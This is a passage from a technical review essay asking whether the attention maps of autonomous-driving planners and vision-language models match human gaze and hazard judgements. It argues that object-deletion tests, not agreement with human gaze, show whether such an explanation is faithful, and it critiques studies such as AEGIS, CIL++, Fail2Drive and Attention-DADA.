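Koorathota and colleagues kept five layers because overlap with gaze fell after the fifth. Accuracy did not drop, but this doesn't show that the overlap was the reason. A smaller network may suit a small dataset, and they did not try removing layers by any other criterion.

In the virtual city, the area around the driver's gaze contained nearly everything the model used, but on the real roads of DR(eye)VE, a model that saw only this area did no better than guessing. Koorathota and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from masking as not significant, but their table of tests gives p-values of 0.006 for the virtual city and below 0.001 for DR(eye)VE.

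On real roads, then, the information the model needed was mostly outside the places where the driver looked, so a map that matched the driver's gaze more closely would be a worse explanation of the model. This may be partly because their tasks differ. A driver about to turn already knows the direction and looks for traffic, while the model has to infer the direction from clues such as the shape of the road.

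### Predicting accidents

*Mind the Gap* (Ryu and Wallraven, 2026) has much stronger human data. Ryu and Wallraven built the Attention-DADA dataset from 50 accident videos and 50 safe ones in DADA-2000. From each video, they took the six seconds ending half a second before the collision (or before the end of a safe video) and cut them into five overlapping two-second clips. Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 clips in random order while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After each clip, they said whether an accident was about to happen.

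Five vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, did the same task. The table gives F1 scores for people, one of the two commercial models, and the best of the three open models.

| Seconds before the event | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | InternVL-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 to 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 5.5 to 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 4.5 to 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
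| 3.5 to 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 2.5 to 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

People's accuracy rose from 0.457 to 0.881 as the event came closer, while the models improved only a little. Agreement among people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters), rose from 0.125 to 0.766. All five models date from 2025, so the gap in accuracy may be out of date, but the comparison of attention is of more lasting interest.

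Ryu and Wallraven did not use attention weights. For the open models they used Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The resulting maps are too sparse to compare with gaze directly, so they divided each frame into seven classes of region: flat surfaces such as road, people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs, buildings and other structures, vegetation and terrain, and sky. They scored each class by dividing the heat map's total inside it by its area. They then ranked the classes for the model and for people and compared the rankings by τ. To get a human reference score, they compared each person with the other participants in the same way.

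InternVL-3 agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, by about the same amount in all five time windows. Prompts such as "Pay special attention to the vehicle" did not change this, nor did brightening the places where people had looked. Ryu and Wallraven also describe four clips chosen to show high and low agreement. In the two where people's priorities stayed the same over time, τ was between 0.62 and 0.95, so 81 to 98 per cent of the pairs were in the same order. Agreement fell in the other two, where people shifted their attention, for example to an overpass or an overhead sign. In one case where people predicted the outcome correctly and the model did not, τ was −0.4.

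A comparison of clips on which a model was more or less accurate gives a more typical value of τ. With the attention prompts, τ in safe videos averaged 0.46 overall, which means that the model and people ranked about 73 per cent of pairs in the same order. The average was 0.481 for the 208 more accurate cases and 0.355 for the 42 less accurate ones, the only significant difference in six such comparisons. If none of the six effects were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of at least one p-value below 0.01. In the accident videos, a higher τ was not associated with more accurate predictions under any of the three set-ups.

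The human gaze maps were quite similar to one another, with a CC between 0.71 and 0.75 in every window. Some of this agreement may arise because everyone saw a cross in the middle of the screen before each two-second clip, and so started looking from the same point.

The seven classes seriously limit what the study can show about which objects matter. All vehicles, including motorcycles and bicycles, belong to one class, so in the junction scene a model that highlighted the departing car could get the same τ as one that highlighted the crossing car. The order of sky and vegetation also counts as much as the order of vehicles and people. The study does not report the τ of a fixed central map, which would probably rank road and vehicles above sky, as most people do. A τ of 0.46 could therefore reflect anything from real agreement about the scene to a shared preference for the lower middle of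 the picture.

### A fork in the road

An earlier study, *Seeing What Matters* (Ryu, Ju and Wallraven, 2025), used virtual reality to create an accident that nobody could stage on a real road. It recorded 71 drivers as they approached a fork, knowing that one branch led off a cliff. As the car got close, trees suddenly blocked the safe branch, and the driver had to choose at once. Another 30 people watched short clips of the approach and predicted which way each driver would go, as did vision-language models and image-only models.

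People predicted better than the models until just before the event, when the models overtook them. As the event approached, people shifted their attention towards important parts of the scene, while the models' attention stayed much the same. Agreement between human and model attention fell as the models' predictions improved, and ended up low to zero for both kinds of model.

This result separates accuracy from resemblance more clearly than Attention-DADA does, because the models became more accurate while their attention became less like people's. One possible reason is that the car's own movement reveals which branch it is taking at the end. A model could use the sideways shift of the whole picture, while people watched the trees and the cliff. The result comes from one scene with one decision between two branches, so agreement could be quite different in ordinary traffic.

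### How much carries over to planners

| Study | What the model does | Source of the machine's map |
|---|---|---|
| Hwu and colleagues | predicts steering and speed from one image | relevance propagation |
| Koorathota and colleagues | predicts a left or right turn | attention weights |
| Ryu and Wallraven | predicts whether an accident is coming | Input × Gradient |
| *Seeing What Matters* | predicts which branch a driver takes | attention across objects |

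The numbers carry over poorly to planners. A planner is usually given its route, so it does not need the clues a turn classifier uses. An accident predictor has to detect that something is wrong somewhere in the image, but it does not have to choose a speed. Planners built on vision-language models are closer to the systems in Attention-DADA, but training them to drive may change which parts of the image they use. The methods also differ, so a low score for Input × Gradient is not evidence about attention weights.

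The finding most likely to hold for planners is that a model can do its task well even if its map doesn't match where people look. The fork study found this, and Attention-DADA found no link between task performance and a match with human gaze in accident videos. The closest evidence from an actual planner is a report by Porres and colleagues that the activation maps of CIL++, their three-camera planner, are "far from human-readable" even when it drives perfectly. They based this on their experience with the model and did not measure the maps against gaze.

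However, *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that large general-purpose models with no training on gaze prioritise much the same places as people who are searching a scene for an object, even when the object is absent. The paper suggests that this could help automated vehicles anticipate where hazards may appear, but says that it needs testing on moving scenes. People who search for a named object also have a clearer goal than drivers do, which probably makes their gaze easier to predict.

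A direct test on a planner is feasible because CIL++ drives in the CARLA simulator, where Govil and colleagues recorded drivers' gaze. Researchers could run the planner on such recordings and show the same drives, with the route marked, to several more viewers to get a human reference score. They could use the simulator's object outlines to turn the attention and gaze maps into scores for individual cars and pedestrians instead of whole classes. The average gaze map would be the baseline. Frames in which people looked away from the centre would need a separate score, because a fixed map does nearly as well as anything else on the other frames.

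## When planner attention and human judgement disagree, which is wrong?

Suppose a planner's attention is highest on a departing car, but people mark a crossing car as the one that matters. The attention score may not reflect which car influences the plan, the planner may be responding to the wrong car, or the people may have overlooked something. Comparing attention with human marks cannot distinguish these possibilities. We also need to know whether deleting each object changes the plan.

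### Eight cases

Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations. The names in the fourth column are labels for use below.

| High attention? | Deleting it changes the plan? | Marked by people? | Most likely meaning | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | sound explanation | whether the response is strong and early enough |
| yes | yes | no | visible shortcut: the planner relies on something irrelevant | move the object to where it cannot matter; ask people again |
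| yes | no | yes | hazard on watch: it could become dangerous but has no effect yet | make the object brake or swerve; delete it together with its neighbours |
| yes | no | no | misleading weight | change the object's speed; check the length of its value vector |
| no | yes | yes | missing cause: the planner responds sensibly, but attention does not show it | list the objects in other orders; try other attention scores |
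| no | yes | no | hidden shortcut | list the objects in other orders; then move or alter the object |
| no | no | yes | missed hazard, or one that needs no response yet | bring the hazard closer in steps until a person would act |
| no | no | no | bystander | delete it together with similar objects |

Attention agrees with human judgement in four of these cases, but it misidentifies what changes the plan in two of them (the hazard on watch and the hidden shortcut). It also does so in two of the four cases where it disagrees with human judgement. Agreement alone therefore does not show that an explanation is faithful, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns that metrics based on agreement can give a correct explanation an unfairly low score.

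A planner can drive badly even when the explanation of its behaviour is correct. When Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the ego vehicle very close to an obstacle, PlanT 2.0 still planned to go around it but did not steer more sharply, so the planned path ran into the obstacle. The expert had always changed lanes in much the same way, so the training data contained no sharper lane changes to imitate. An explanation that named the obstacle would have been correct, even though the plan was unsafe.

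The yes-or-no answers also hide differences of degree. Suppose the noise floor is 2.0 metres per second and a marked object has low attention. If deleting the object changes the planned speed by 2.1 metres per second, it counts as a missing cause and the explanation is at fault, but if the change is 1.9, it counts as a missed hazard and the planner is at fault. Cases near a cut-off are best left undecided.

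### The junction, object by object

In the example from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, the departing car has high attention, but deleting it barely changes the plan. Whether annotators mark the car depends on what they are asked. If they are asked to mark only what affects their control decision, they would leave it out, and the high attention would count as misleading. They might include it if asked to mark whatever they would watch, and the car would then count as a possible hazard that the planner is monitoring.

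In either case, the next experiment is to leave the car where it is, set its speed to zero and run the planner again. If the planned speed falls, the planner was using information about the car, but that information required no action in the original scene. If the planned speed stays the same, the weight was no guide to the planner's response and, more urgently, the planner might drive into a car that stops in front of it.

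The crossing car is a missing cause because it has low attention even though it changes the plan and people mark it. The planner and the people are both right about the car, and the attention picture is wrong. Before accepting this conclusion, an engineer should rule out noise from the order of the objects.

The planner's response to the crossing car may also depend on what kind of vehicle it is. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned driving models on altered CARLA scenes. In one type of scene, an emergency vehicle takes the ego vehicle's right of way. When an ordinary car did this instead, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo, a planner built on a vision-language model, collided noticeably more often. They had apparently learned that only emergency vehicles break the rules. A deletion test might therefore find that the crossing vehicle matters to the planner when it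 is an ambulance but not when it is an ordinary car, even though a collision with either would be equally serious.

The cyclist is not in the published example, so suppose that attention to the cyclist is low, deleting the cyclist does not change the plan, and people mark the cyclist as moderately important. The planner may have missed a hazard, or it may have no reason to act yet. A tester can find out by turning the cyclist towards the road a few degrees at a time and noting when the plan first changes. If people would slow down well before that point, the planner has a fault that no explanation of the original scene could have shown.

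### Cones without a sign, and a sign without cones

PlanT 2.0's reaction to construction sites shows how a correct explanation can look wrong. The planner swerved for a site in the opposite lane, and also when Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the site to the right, beside the ego vehicle's path. But it ignored a site in its own lane after they removed the cones behind the warning sign.

These are individual examples without success rates, and they concern the plan at a single moment. *Fail2Drive* tests complete drives. It pairs each altered route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, and combines driving score and success rate into one number out of 100. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. The planner also made a full evasive manoeuvre for a construction site in the next lane, and another for a mailbox on the centre line, where a cone might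 have stood. The benchmark has 100 pairs for 17 types of scene, so the score for one variant probably comes from only a few routes, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 100 to 0. A rule-based expert extended to handle the altered scenes succeeded on 95 per cent of the altered routes, so the scenes were not impossible.

A faithful explanation of the planner's swerve around a site in the next lane would highlight the cones. Most people would rightly object that those cones are not in the way, but changing the explanation to match their judgement would remove the evidence of the fault. In the scene without cones, the same fault appears as a missed hazard, because people would mark the sign and the planner does not respond to it.

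Human marks cannot show which cue a planner uses. TransFuser++, which combines a camera with lidar, relies on the warning sign, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing. The other planner relies on a different part of the site, but annotators would probably mark the whole site for either planner.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the general problem. A model trained to predict an expert's actions learns which observations correlate with them, but training does not distinguish the causes of those actions from other correlates. Giving the model more information can therefore make it drive worse. Gerstenecker and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried adding the ego vehicle's current speed to PlanT 2.0's input. They left the speed out because the harm from causal confusion outweighed the benefit of including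 it.

### Why planners and people diverge

Some disagreements recur because of how planners and people work. One comes from the expert that PlanT 2.0 imitates, which sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The constants are a minimum gap s₀, a time gap T, a maximum acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. The last term, (s\*/s)², accounts for the vehicle ahead.

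Suppose the constants have typical values (s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1 and b = 1.5 metres per second squared) and the ego vehicle is travelling at 8 metres per second with a gap of 25 metres to the car ahead. If that car is travelling at 10 metres per second, s\* is about 7.5 metres and the last term is only 0.09. If it is standing still, s\* is about 40 metres and the term is 2.6, enough to make the ego vehicle brake.

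A network that imitates this formula needs the speed and distance of the car ahead in every frame, including the many frames in which that car turns out to have no effect. This may be why attention stays on the departing car. The expert handles crossing traffic separately by forecasting collisions, and a crossing car affects the expert's speed only when their forecast paths meet. If this explanation is right, the weight on the departing car fairly shows what the planner checks, though it would mislead anyone who read it as the cause of the plan. Setting the car's speed to zero, as in the junction experiment, would test this explanation.

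Drivers and planners also have different planning horizons. PlanT 2.0's timed waypoints reach two seconds ahead, or 28 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. According to *Gaze Strategies in Driving*, the fixations that drivers use for steering also fall about two seconds ahead, but drivers look further ahead between them. A driver may therefore look at a car that will reach the junction in five seconds, even if that car doesn't affect the planner's waypoints for the next two.

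A two-second horizon can also make a planner react before people see a reason to. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that PlanT 2.0 planned to slow down before the parked car had moved, because it had learned to anticipate the manoeuvre from the arrangement of parked cars. When they placed the ego vehicle less than six metres from the car, the planner instead predicted normal driving at 36 kilometres per hour and a collision, because no training example had the car pulling out so late. People would probably worry more about the parked car as it got closer, but the planner stopped responding to it at close range, where a response mattered most. Deletion tests at eight metres and at five could therefore put the same car in different rows of the table.

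A simpler difference between planners and drivers is their field of view. PlanT 2.0 receives objects up to 50 metres behind the vehicle as readily as those in front, while a driver has to check a mirror. Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, recorded 13 drivers making 91 left turns at busy junctions in Delft. The drivers looked within two degrees of 72.8 per cent of the relevant road users and 27.8 per cent of the irrelevant ones. One of the researchers judged relevance from the right-of-way situation, and counted road users who had left the junction before the driver arrived as irrelevant. By that standard, the drivers' central vision missed more than a quarter of the relevant road users. A planner that gave weight to those road users would match the drivers' gaze less well but might drive better.

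For people, noticing a hazard and acting on it are also separate steps. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* describes hazard perception as detecting a hazard, judging its risk and then responding. In studies it reviews, novices often detected hazards as early as experienced drivers but took longer to respond. An importance label can record either of the first two steps, whereas deletion measures only the response. The two can therefore disagree about a hazard even when the same person labels it and drives.

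Some objects get attention only because they are where someone is checking. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) discusses a driver who is about to go straight over a junction and glances right, where a cyclist is riding away. If the glance is coded by its target, it is recorded as "cyclist". But the driver was probably checking for traffic from the right, and the useful information was that none was coming. The cyclist was merely the most visible thing there.

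An object-level planner has no token for an empty side road, so its attention cannot match that of a driver who checks one, even if the planner handles empty side roads perfectly. Deletion cannot test whether it does, because there is no object to delete. Instead, the experimenter can add a car to the side road and check whether the planner gives way.

### Should a planner attend like a person?

The human may be the one who is wrong, because people have to guess where to look next and can guess badly. *Confident but incomplete* studied deadlocks at T-junctions, where it is unclear who should go first. In many cases, drivers had not looked at one of the other vehicles involved, or could not see it, yet felt fairly sure who had priority. In a simulated junction task described in *Gaze movements and spatial working memory in collision avoidance*, a representative participant detected only 55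 per cent of the collisions, and in one trial missed the colliding car despite looking straight at it. Drivers can also respond to a hazard before their eyes reach it, as they did in an experiment cited in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*.

Stapel and colleagues add that machine perception can process the whole scene at once and does not tire. A planner built on it does not need to copy a human strategy for coping with narrow vision. They also warn against treating what drivers usually attend to as what they should attend to, especially in situations that defy expectations. I find this convincing as an argument against using gaze as a target, but less so as a defence of whatever a planner does, because, as they also say, machine perception is reliable only in conditions similar to those it was trained in.

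The case for a human standard rests on people's knowledge of hazards, not on their eye movements. PlanT 2.0 learned only from successful drives, which don't show what happens when a vehicle fails to stop for hay bales across the road. Any driver knows this without having seen it. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road in *Fail2Drive*, PlanT 2.0's score dropped by 69.5 per cent, although it received the exact position of every obstacle. An engineer who looked only at the planner's own responses would find them consistent, so recognising that they are wrong requires human knowledge of hazards.

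Some evidence suggests that people's judgements about which objects are irrelevant are useful too. Roelofs and colleagues trained a motion forecaster while randomly deleting road users that nobody had marked as influencing the driver. Its average error on new scenes fell from 0.395 to 0.373 metres, and it became less sensitive to such deletions. In another version of the model, deleting surrounding road users regardless of type increased the error, but deleting only stationary ones did not. Knowing which objects to disregard seems to matter, although the gains are modest and these models forecast motion rather than drive.

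Physics and geometry offer another outside standard besides human judgement. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) proposes CADET, a method that uses them to decide which influences on a planner are spurious, without retraining the planner. Geometry can establish, for example, that the construction site in the next lane does not block the path. It seems less able to settle, on its own, whether a cyclist on the pavement is about to swerve. That takes experience, and some people's experience counts for more than others'. *Self-explaining roads* cites a study in which all drivers looked at conspicuous objects, but only experienced drivers looked at inconspicuous things that were crucial for driving.

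Planner attention and human judgement mostly concern different questions. The limits of human vision are relevant to how a planner should gather information, and there is no reason for its attention weights to resemble a gaze map. Human knowledge of hazards is relevant to how the planner should respond to the objects around it. It makes sense to apply this knowledge to the planner's responses, by asking people which objects should change the plan and then deleting or inserting those objects to check whether the plan changes. Applying it to the attention weights answers neither question. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further. It treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives an explanation, not a property of the explanation itself, and it treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI as an ethical issue.

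### Letting the drive decide

In the remaining cases, the planner responds to an object that people insist is irrelevant. People may have missed something, such as the front car in a queue braking before the cars behind it. A simulator can help settle the disagreement by keeping the object in the simulated world but removing it from the planner's list of objects. If collisions or emergency braking then become more common, the planner's response was justified. If nothing gets worse over many runs, or the driving improves, people were probably right.

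Annotators have to judge road users in the same groupings that the experiment deletes. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) criticises the test by Roelofs and colleagues because annotators judged road users one at a time, while the test deleted them in groups. Ten parked cars may each be irrelevant alone but together narrow the road enough to slow a careful driver.

Potential hazards need another adjustment. A cyclist on the pavement stays there in almost every run, so a planner that ignores cyclists would nearly always appear correct in ordinary simulation. The experimenter has to make the cyclist swerve in some runs and then estimate how often a real cyclist would swerve. That estimate has to come from accident records or from people who know the road, because the simulator cannot provide it.

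## Does training a planner to attend like people make its explanations better?

Researchers can train a planner to attend to the places where people look, or to the kinds of objects that people consider important. They can give the planner a predicted gaze map as an input, or penalise it during training when its attention differs from a target map. Planners trained in these ways often drive better in simulators, and their attention maps look more sensible. It is much less clear that the maps show more accurately how the planner decides.

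### Masking the camera image

*Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents* (2019) is an early example of the input route. Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues recorded the gaze of people driving in a virtual-reality version of CARLA and trained a network to predict where a driver would look. They then trained five driving networks to copy the controls of CARLA's automated driver, each with different images, and measured the error on 150,000 new frames.

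| Images given to the driving network | Average error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.0153 |
| Darkened outside the predicted gaze | 0.0162 |
| Blacked out outside the predicted gaze | 0.0168 |
| Blacked out outside the average gaze map | 0.0385 |
| Ordinary and blacked-out images, in two branches | 0.0114 |

Blacking out everything beyond the predicted gaze reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas using the fixed average gaze map more than doubled the error. The predicted maps therefore kept most of what the network needed, and not only because they covered the middle of the road. The version with two branches had the lowest error, 25.5 per cent below that of the network given ordinary images. Part of this gain may come from its size, because it had a second set of image-processing layers and was not compared with a version that had two branches of ordinary images. The test also did not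 have the networks drive.

Makrigiorgos and colleagues expected the masks to reveal "which parts of the visual input the agent is actually paying attention to". This is partly right for the blacked-out version, because a black pixel cannot affect the output directly. But the mask doesn't show which of the remaining pixels the network uses, so the network may be responding to a car or to the kerb beside it. The claim fails for the most accurate version, because one of its branches receives the whole image.

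Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *M2DA*, applied the idea to a planner with three cameras and lidar. A separate network, trained on four gaze datasets, predicts where a driver would look, and M2DA uses the prediction to reweight the camera image. On a CARLA benchmark of long routes, the driving score rose from 69.8 to 72.6 when they added the gaze component to the otherwise complete planner. The scores varied by 5.6 and 5.7 points across three repeats, so the gain could be chance. With the gaze component, the planner committed fewer infractions but completed less of its routes, 89.7 per cent, down from 95.1.

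The study measured driving performance, but not agreement with people or the causal effect of objects. One of its example pictures shows "M2DA" attending to a pedestrian about to cross. The heat map is the gaze network's prediction, which the system computes before the planner runs, so it would look the same even if the planner ignored the pedestrian.

### Adding attention to the training loss

The other route leaves the input alone and changes what training rewards:

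total loss = driving loss + λ × D(target, attention)

The driving loss measures how far the planner's output is from the expert's or, in reinforcement learning, how poorly its actions are rewarded. The target is a map of where attention should fall, and D measures how far the planner's attention is from that map, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. λ sets the trade-off between driving accuracy and a closer match to the target. The planner doesn't use the target map after training, so it can drive without a gaze predictor.

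Porres and colleagues used this method on CIL++, the three-camera planner whose activation maps they had found unreadable. They built their target from the simulator's labels rather than from human gaze. It marks every vehicle, pedestrian, traffic light, sign, lane marking and road border within 20 or 40 metres. They describe these choices as assumptions about what a regular driver focuses on. They set λ to 10, the largest of the seven values they tried, because it gave the best driving.

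Suppose an image has four cells, containing the departing car, the crossing car, a lane marking and a tree, and the target gives one third to each of the first three. If the planner puts 0.6 of its attention on the crossing car, 0.1 on the departing car, 0.1 on the lane marking and 0.2 on the tree, the divergence is 0.61. If it instead puts 0.3 on each of the first three and 0.1 on the tree, the divergence is 0.11. With λ = 10, this more even spread lowers the total loss by about 5. The driving loss in CIL++ cannot exceed 2, because steering and acceleration both lie between −1 and 1 and each has a weight of 0.5. Training therefore pushes the planner to spread its attention over all the cars and lane markings, even in a scene where only one of the cars matters.

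The effect on driving was large. With 14 hours of training data, the share of routes completed successfully in a new town rose from 41 to 79 per cent. The rate still reached 71 per cent when the target maps contained realistic errors. With 55 hours of more varied data, success rose only from 70 to 73 per cent, but the driving score, which also counts infractions, rose from 36 to 58.

Porres and colleagues judged the attention maps by eye. In one of their examples, a planner trained with the attention loss and one trained without it both brake for a pedestrian, but only the first planner's map shows the pedestrian clearly. They present this as a gain in interpretability. Since both planners brake, braking does not depend on having the clearer map, and that map may not show why the planner brakes.

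### A target taken from human gaze

*AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human gaze to guide a driving agent's attention. Twenty people drove in virtual reality through six kinds of scenario, producing 1.2 million frames, and a network learned to predict their gaze. The agent, which controlled only throttle and brake, was trained by reinforcement learning. During the first 500 steps of training, an extra loss with λ = 0.05 pulled its attention towards the predicted gaze. After that, its attention was free to change.

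In a town not used for training, the agent trained with the gaze loss succeeded in 65 per cent of left turns, compared with 33 per cent for an agent trained without it. When following another car, their success rates were 62 and 18 per cent, but the rate for the agent trained with the gaze loss had a spread of 48 points.

For scenes with hidden pedestrians and vehicles, Zhuang and colleagues also tried other targets, including a random map and a class activation map, which a network produces without human data. The averages below are over their four types of scene.

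| Target for the agent's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 75% |
| Class activation map | 72% |
| Random map | 51% |
| No target | 56% |

A random target did not help, so the benefit depends on where the target directs attention. But a target made without human input worked almost as well as human gaze. Most of the improvement seems to come from directing the agent's attention to useful regions, which can be found with or without gaze data.

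AEGIS is the only one of these projects that compared the trained driving agent's attention with a map derived from gaze. In car following, the correlation was 0.43 for the agent trained with the gaze loss and 0.24 for the agent trained without it. In left turns, the figures were 0.25 and 0.18. The map came from the same gaze network that supplied the training target, and that network's correlation with recorded gaze was only 0.46.

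Eighty people also ranked videos of three agents by how easy they were to understand, how well they met expectations and how safe they seemed. The AEGIS agent did best on average. These rankings measure plausibility, and viewers may have preferred AEGIS partly because it drove better, since the videos showed both the attention and the driving.

### Naming an object before planning

Planners built on language models can also be trained to describe their focus in words. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Drive*, trained a small vision-language model to describe an important object, point to its image patch, write a short plan and then give eight waypoints. They also trained a version to predict driver gaze, but for planning they used one annotator's choice of object as the target instead of gaze. The annotator chose from candidates proposed by risk formulas and another model, in 13.1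 per cent of the training scenes.

After supervised training, the planner scored 88.9 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes in which other road users do not react. A version that reasoned only in text scored 87.6. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 91.1 and 90.2.

One comparison by Liu and colleagues comes close to testing whether the planner uses the object it names. The chosen patch normally enters the rest of the computation as a vector that depends on the image. They trained another version in which this vector encoded only the patch's position, and the score fell from 88.9 to 88.6. Most of the gain over text therefore did not depend on the vector carrying the patch's appearance. Both versions still received the full image, so the planner might have used information about the object from there.

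Naming an object could help for a simpler reason. The plan involved slowing down in 89.2 per cent of the annotated scenes, so the model could have learned to brake whenever it names an object, regardless of which one. To check this, an experimenter could make the trained model name the departing car instead of the crossing car and see whether the waypoints change. If they stayed the same, the named object would not be a reason for the decision.

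### Overlap with object classes

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained their planner, DTCP, with an extra loss that needs no target map and makes the planner's feature maps respond to different parts of the image. They argue that the resulting features support "human-level interpretability" because they coincide with meaningful regions such as road users. They compared the features with object classes, not with where people looked or what they marked.

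The driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 on one set of routes. The evaluation of the maps used EigenCam, which extracts the dominant pattern from the last layer of the image encoder, and compared the highlighted area with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. The figures are for one of four towns, and results in the other three are similar.

| Measure | Without the extra loss | DTCP |
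|---|---|---|
| Share of the boxes that the map covers | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Share of the map that lies inside boxes | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A map can cover more of the boxes simply by covering more of the image, so the increase in the first row is not clear evidence of improvement. If the share of the map inside the boxes stays at 2 per cent while its coverage of the boxes triples, the highlighted area must have roughly tripled too. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded averages, but it fits a loss designed to spread features widely. About 98 per cent of what DTCP's maps highlight is outside the boxes.

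Overlap with object classes can show that a map is legible, meaning that its bright regions correspond to things with names. It cannot show that people would look at those things, since people also ignore many cars and signs, or that the planner used them. EigenCam works on the image encoder alone, so changing the later layers that turn features into steering would not change the map.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn did relate the maps to the output by correlating the total amount of highlighting with steering. The correlations for DTCP's two steering predictions were 0.12 and 0.19, which account for 1.5 and 3.5 per cent of the variation. For the original planner they were −0.22 and −0.06. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn took the change from negative to positive as evidence that attention had moved to relevant cues. But the sign of a steering command only distinguishes left from right, so a map that grew brighter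 in right turns would not be more faithful than one that grew brighter in left turns.

### Why agreement stops being a test

Before a planner is trained to attend like people, a match between its attention and human judgement is weak evidence that it uses the objects people marked. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that a planner uses the crossing car. Suppose also that its attention will match the human marks 80 per cent of the time if it uses the car and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A match then raises the probability that the planner uses the car from 50 to 80 per cent.

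Now suppose someone has trained the planner's attention to match human marks. It matches them 95 per cent of the time if the planner uses the car and 90 per cent if it doesn't. Seeing a match then raises the probability that the planner uses the car only from 50 to 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in general, as training gets better at producing a match, the match becomes weaker evidence of anything else.

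Testing on new scenes can show that the planner has learned to produce human-looking attention maps beyond its training images, but the planner may still base its decisions on something else.

The network has several ways to match the target without using all the objects in it. Porres and colleagues applied their loss to the last of four attention layers and averaged its four heads before comparing them with the target. In a simpler case with two heads, the target might divide attention equally between a departing car and a crossing car. One head could put all its weight on the departing car and strongly affect the plan, while the other puts all its weight on the crossing car but has an output close to zero. The average would match the target perfectly, although the heads would pass on almost nothing about the crossing car.

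Information can also bypass the attention weights. CIL++ computes its controls from an average over all tokens, and skip connections carry tokens into that average even if they received no attention. *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (2023), which describes the original CIL++, reports a test that suggests how much information can travel this way. A version without any self-attention layers still succeeded on 70 per cent of busy test routes, compared with 88 per cent for the full model.

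The AEGIS agent has fewer such routes. Its published formula has one attention layer and no skip connection, so all the image information it uses passes through the attention weights. But training only those weights doesn't constrain the value vectors or the convolutional layers that mix neighbouring regions before the attention layer.

Training a planner to attend like people does the most harm when the planner has a fault. If an attention loss moved PlanT 2.0's attention off the cones in the next lane without stopping the swerve, the planner would be harder to debug.

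### The argument from better driving

Defenders of attention training can reply that it changes the planner's decisions as well as its attention map. CIL++'s success rate nearly doubled with this training, which would not have happened if only the map had changed. In AEGIS, training with random targets gave poor results, so it is also unlikely that just any extra loss would have done as well.

The strongest example is a left turn. In the training town, the AEGIS agent and the agent without gaze training each succeeded 71 per cent of the time. The AEGIS agent attended to the oncoming vehicle, while the other agent attended to the pavement. In a new town, the AEGIS agent's success rate fell by 6 points and the other agent's by 38. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the agent without gaze training had been relying on the pavement, a spurious cue that no longer worked.

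This is good evidence that gaze training changed what the agent learned. The evidence that the pavement was the cue is weaker, because it assumes that the attention map explains the agent's behaviour, which is the claim being tested. The new town also had different junctions and a different road layout, and either could have caused the drop.

An attention loss can also improve driving by improving the network's image encoder, because the network must learn to recognise every car and lane marking in order to attend to them. Porres and colleagues compare their loss with auxiliary tasks such as labelling every pixel by object class, which help planners to drive although nobody treats the labels as an explanation. With a better encoder, the planner may respond more reliably to the crossing car through features that the attention weights do not reveal. In that case, training would have improved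 the planner without making the attention weights a better explanation of a particular decision.

### Removing objects before and after training

Researchers can separate these possibilities by running the removal test on two copies of a planner that differ only in λ. They would give both copies the same simulated scenes, first complete and then with one object missing. CARLA can render the scene again without the object, which avoids black patches. AEGIS takes an image of class labels as input, so an experimenter could erase a car by relabelling its pixels as road.

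The invented results below are for the crossing car, where people agree that the vehicle should brake.

| Planner | Attention on the car | Change in acceleration command when the car is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the attention loss | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| With the loss, if only the map changed | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| With the loss, if the planner now uses the car | 0.40 | 0.9 |

The last two rows show identical agreement with people and differ only in the removal result. None of the six papers reports such a comparison among its main results.

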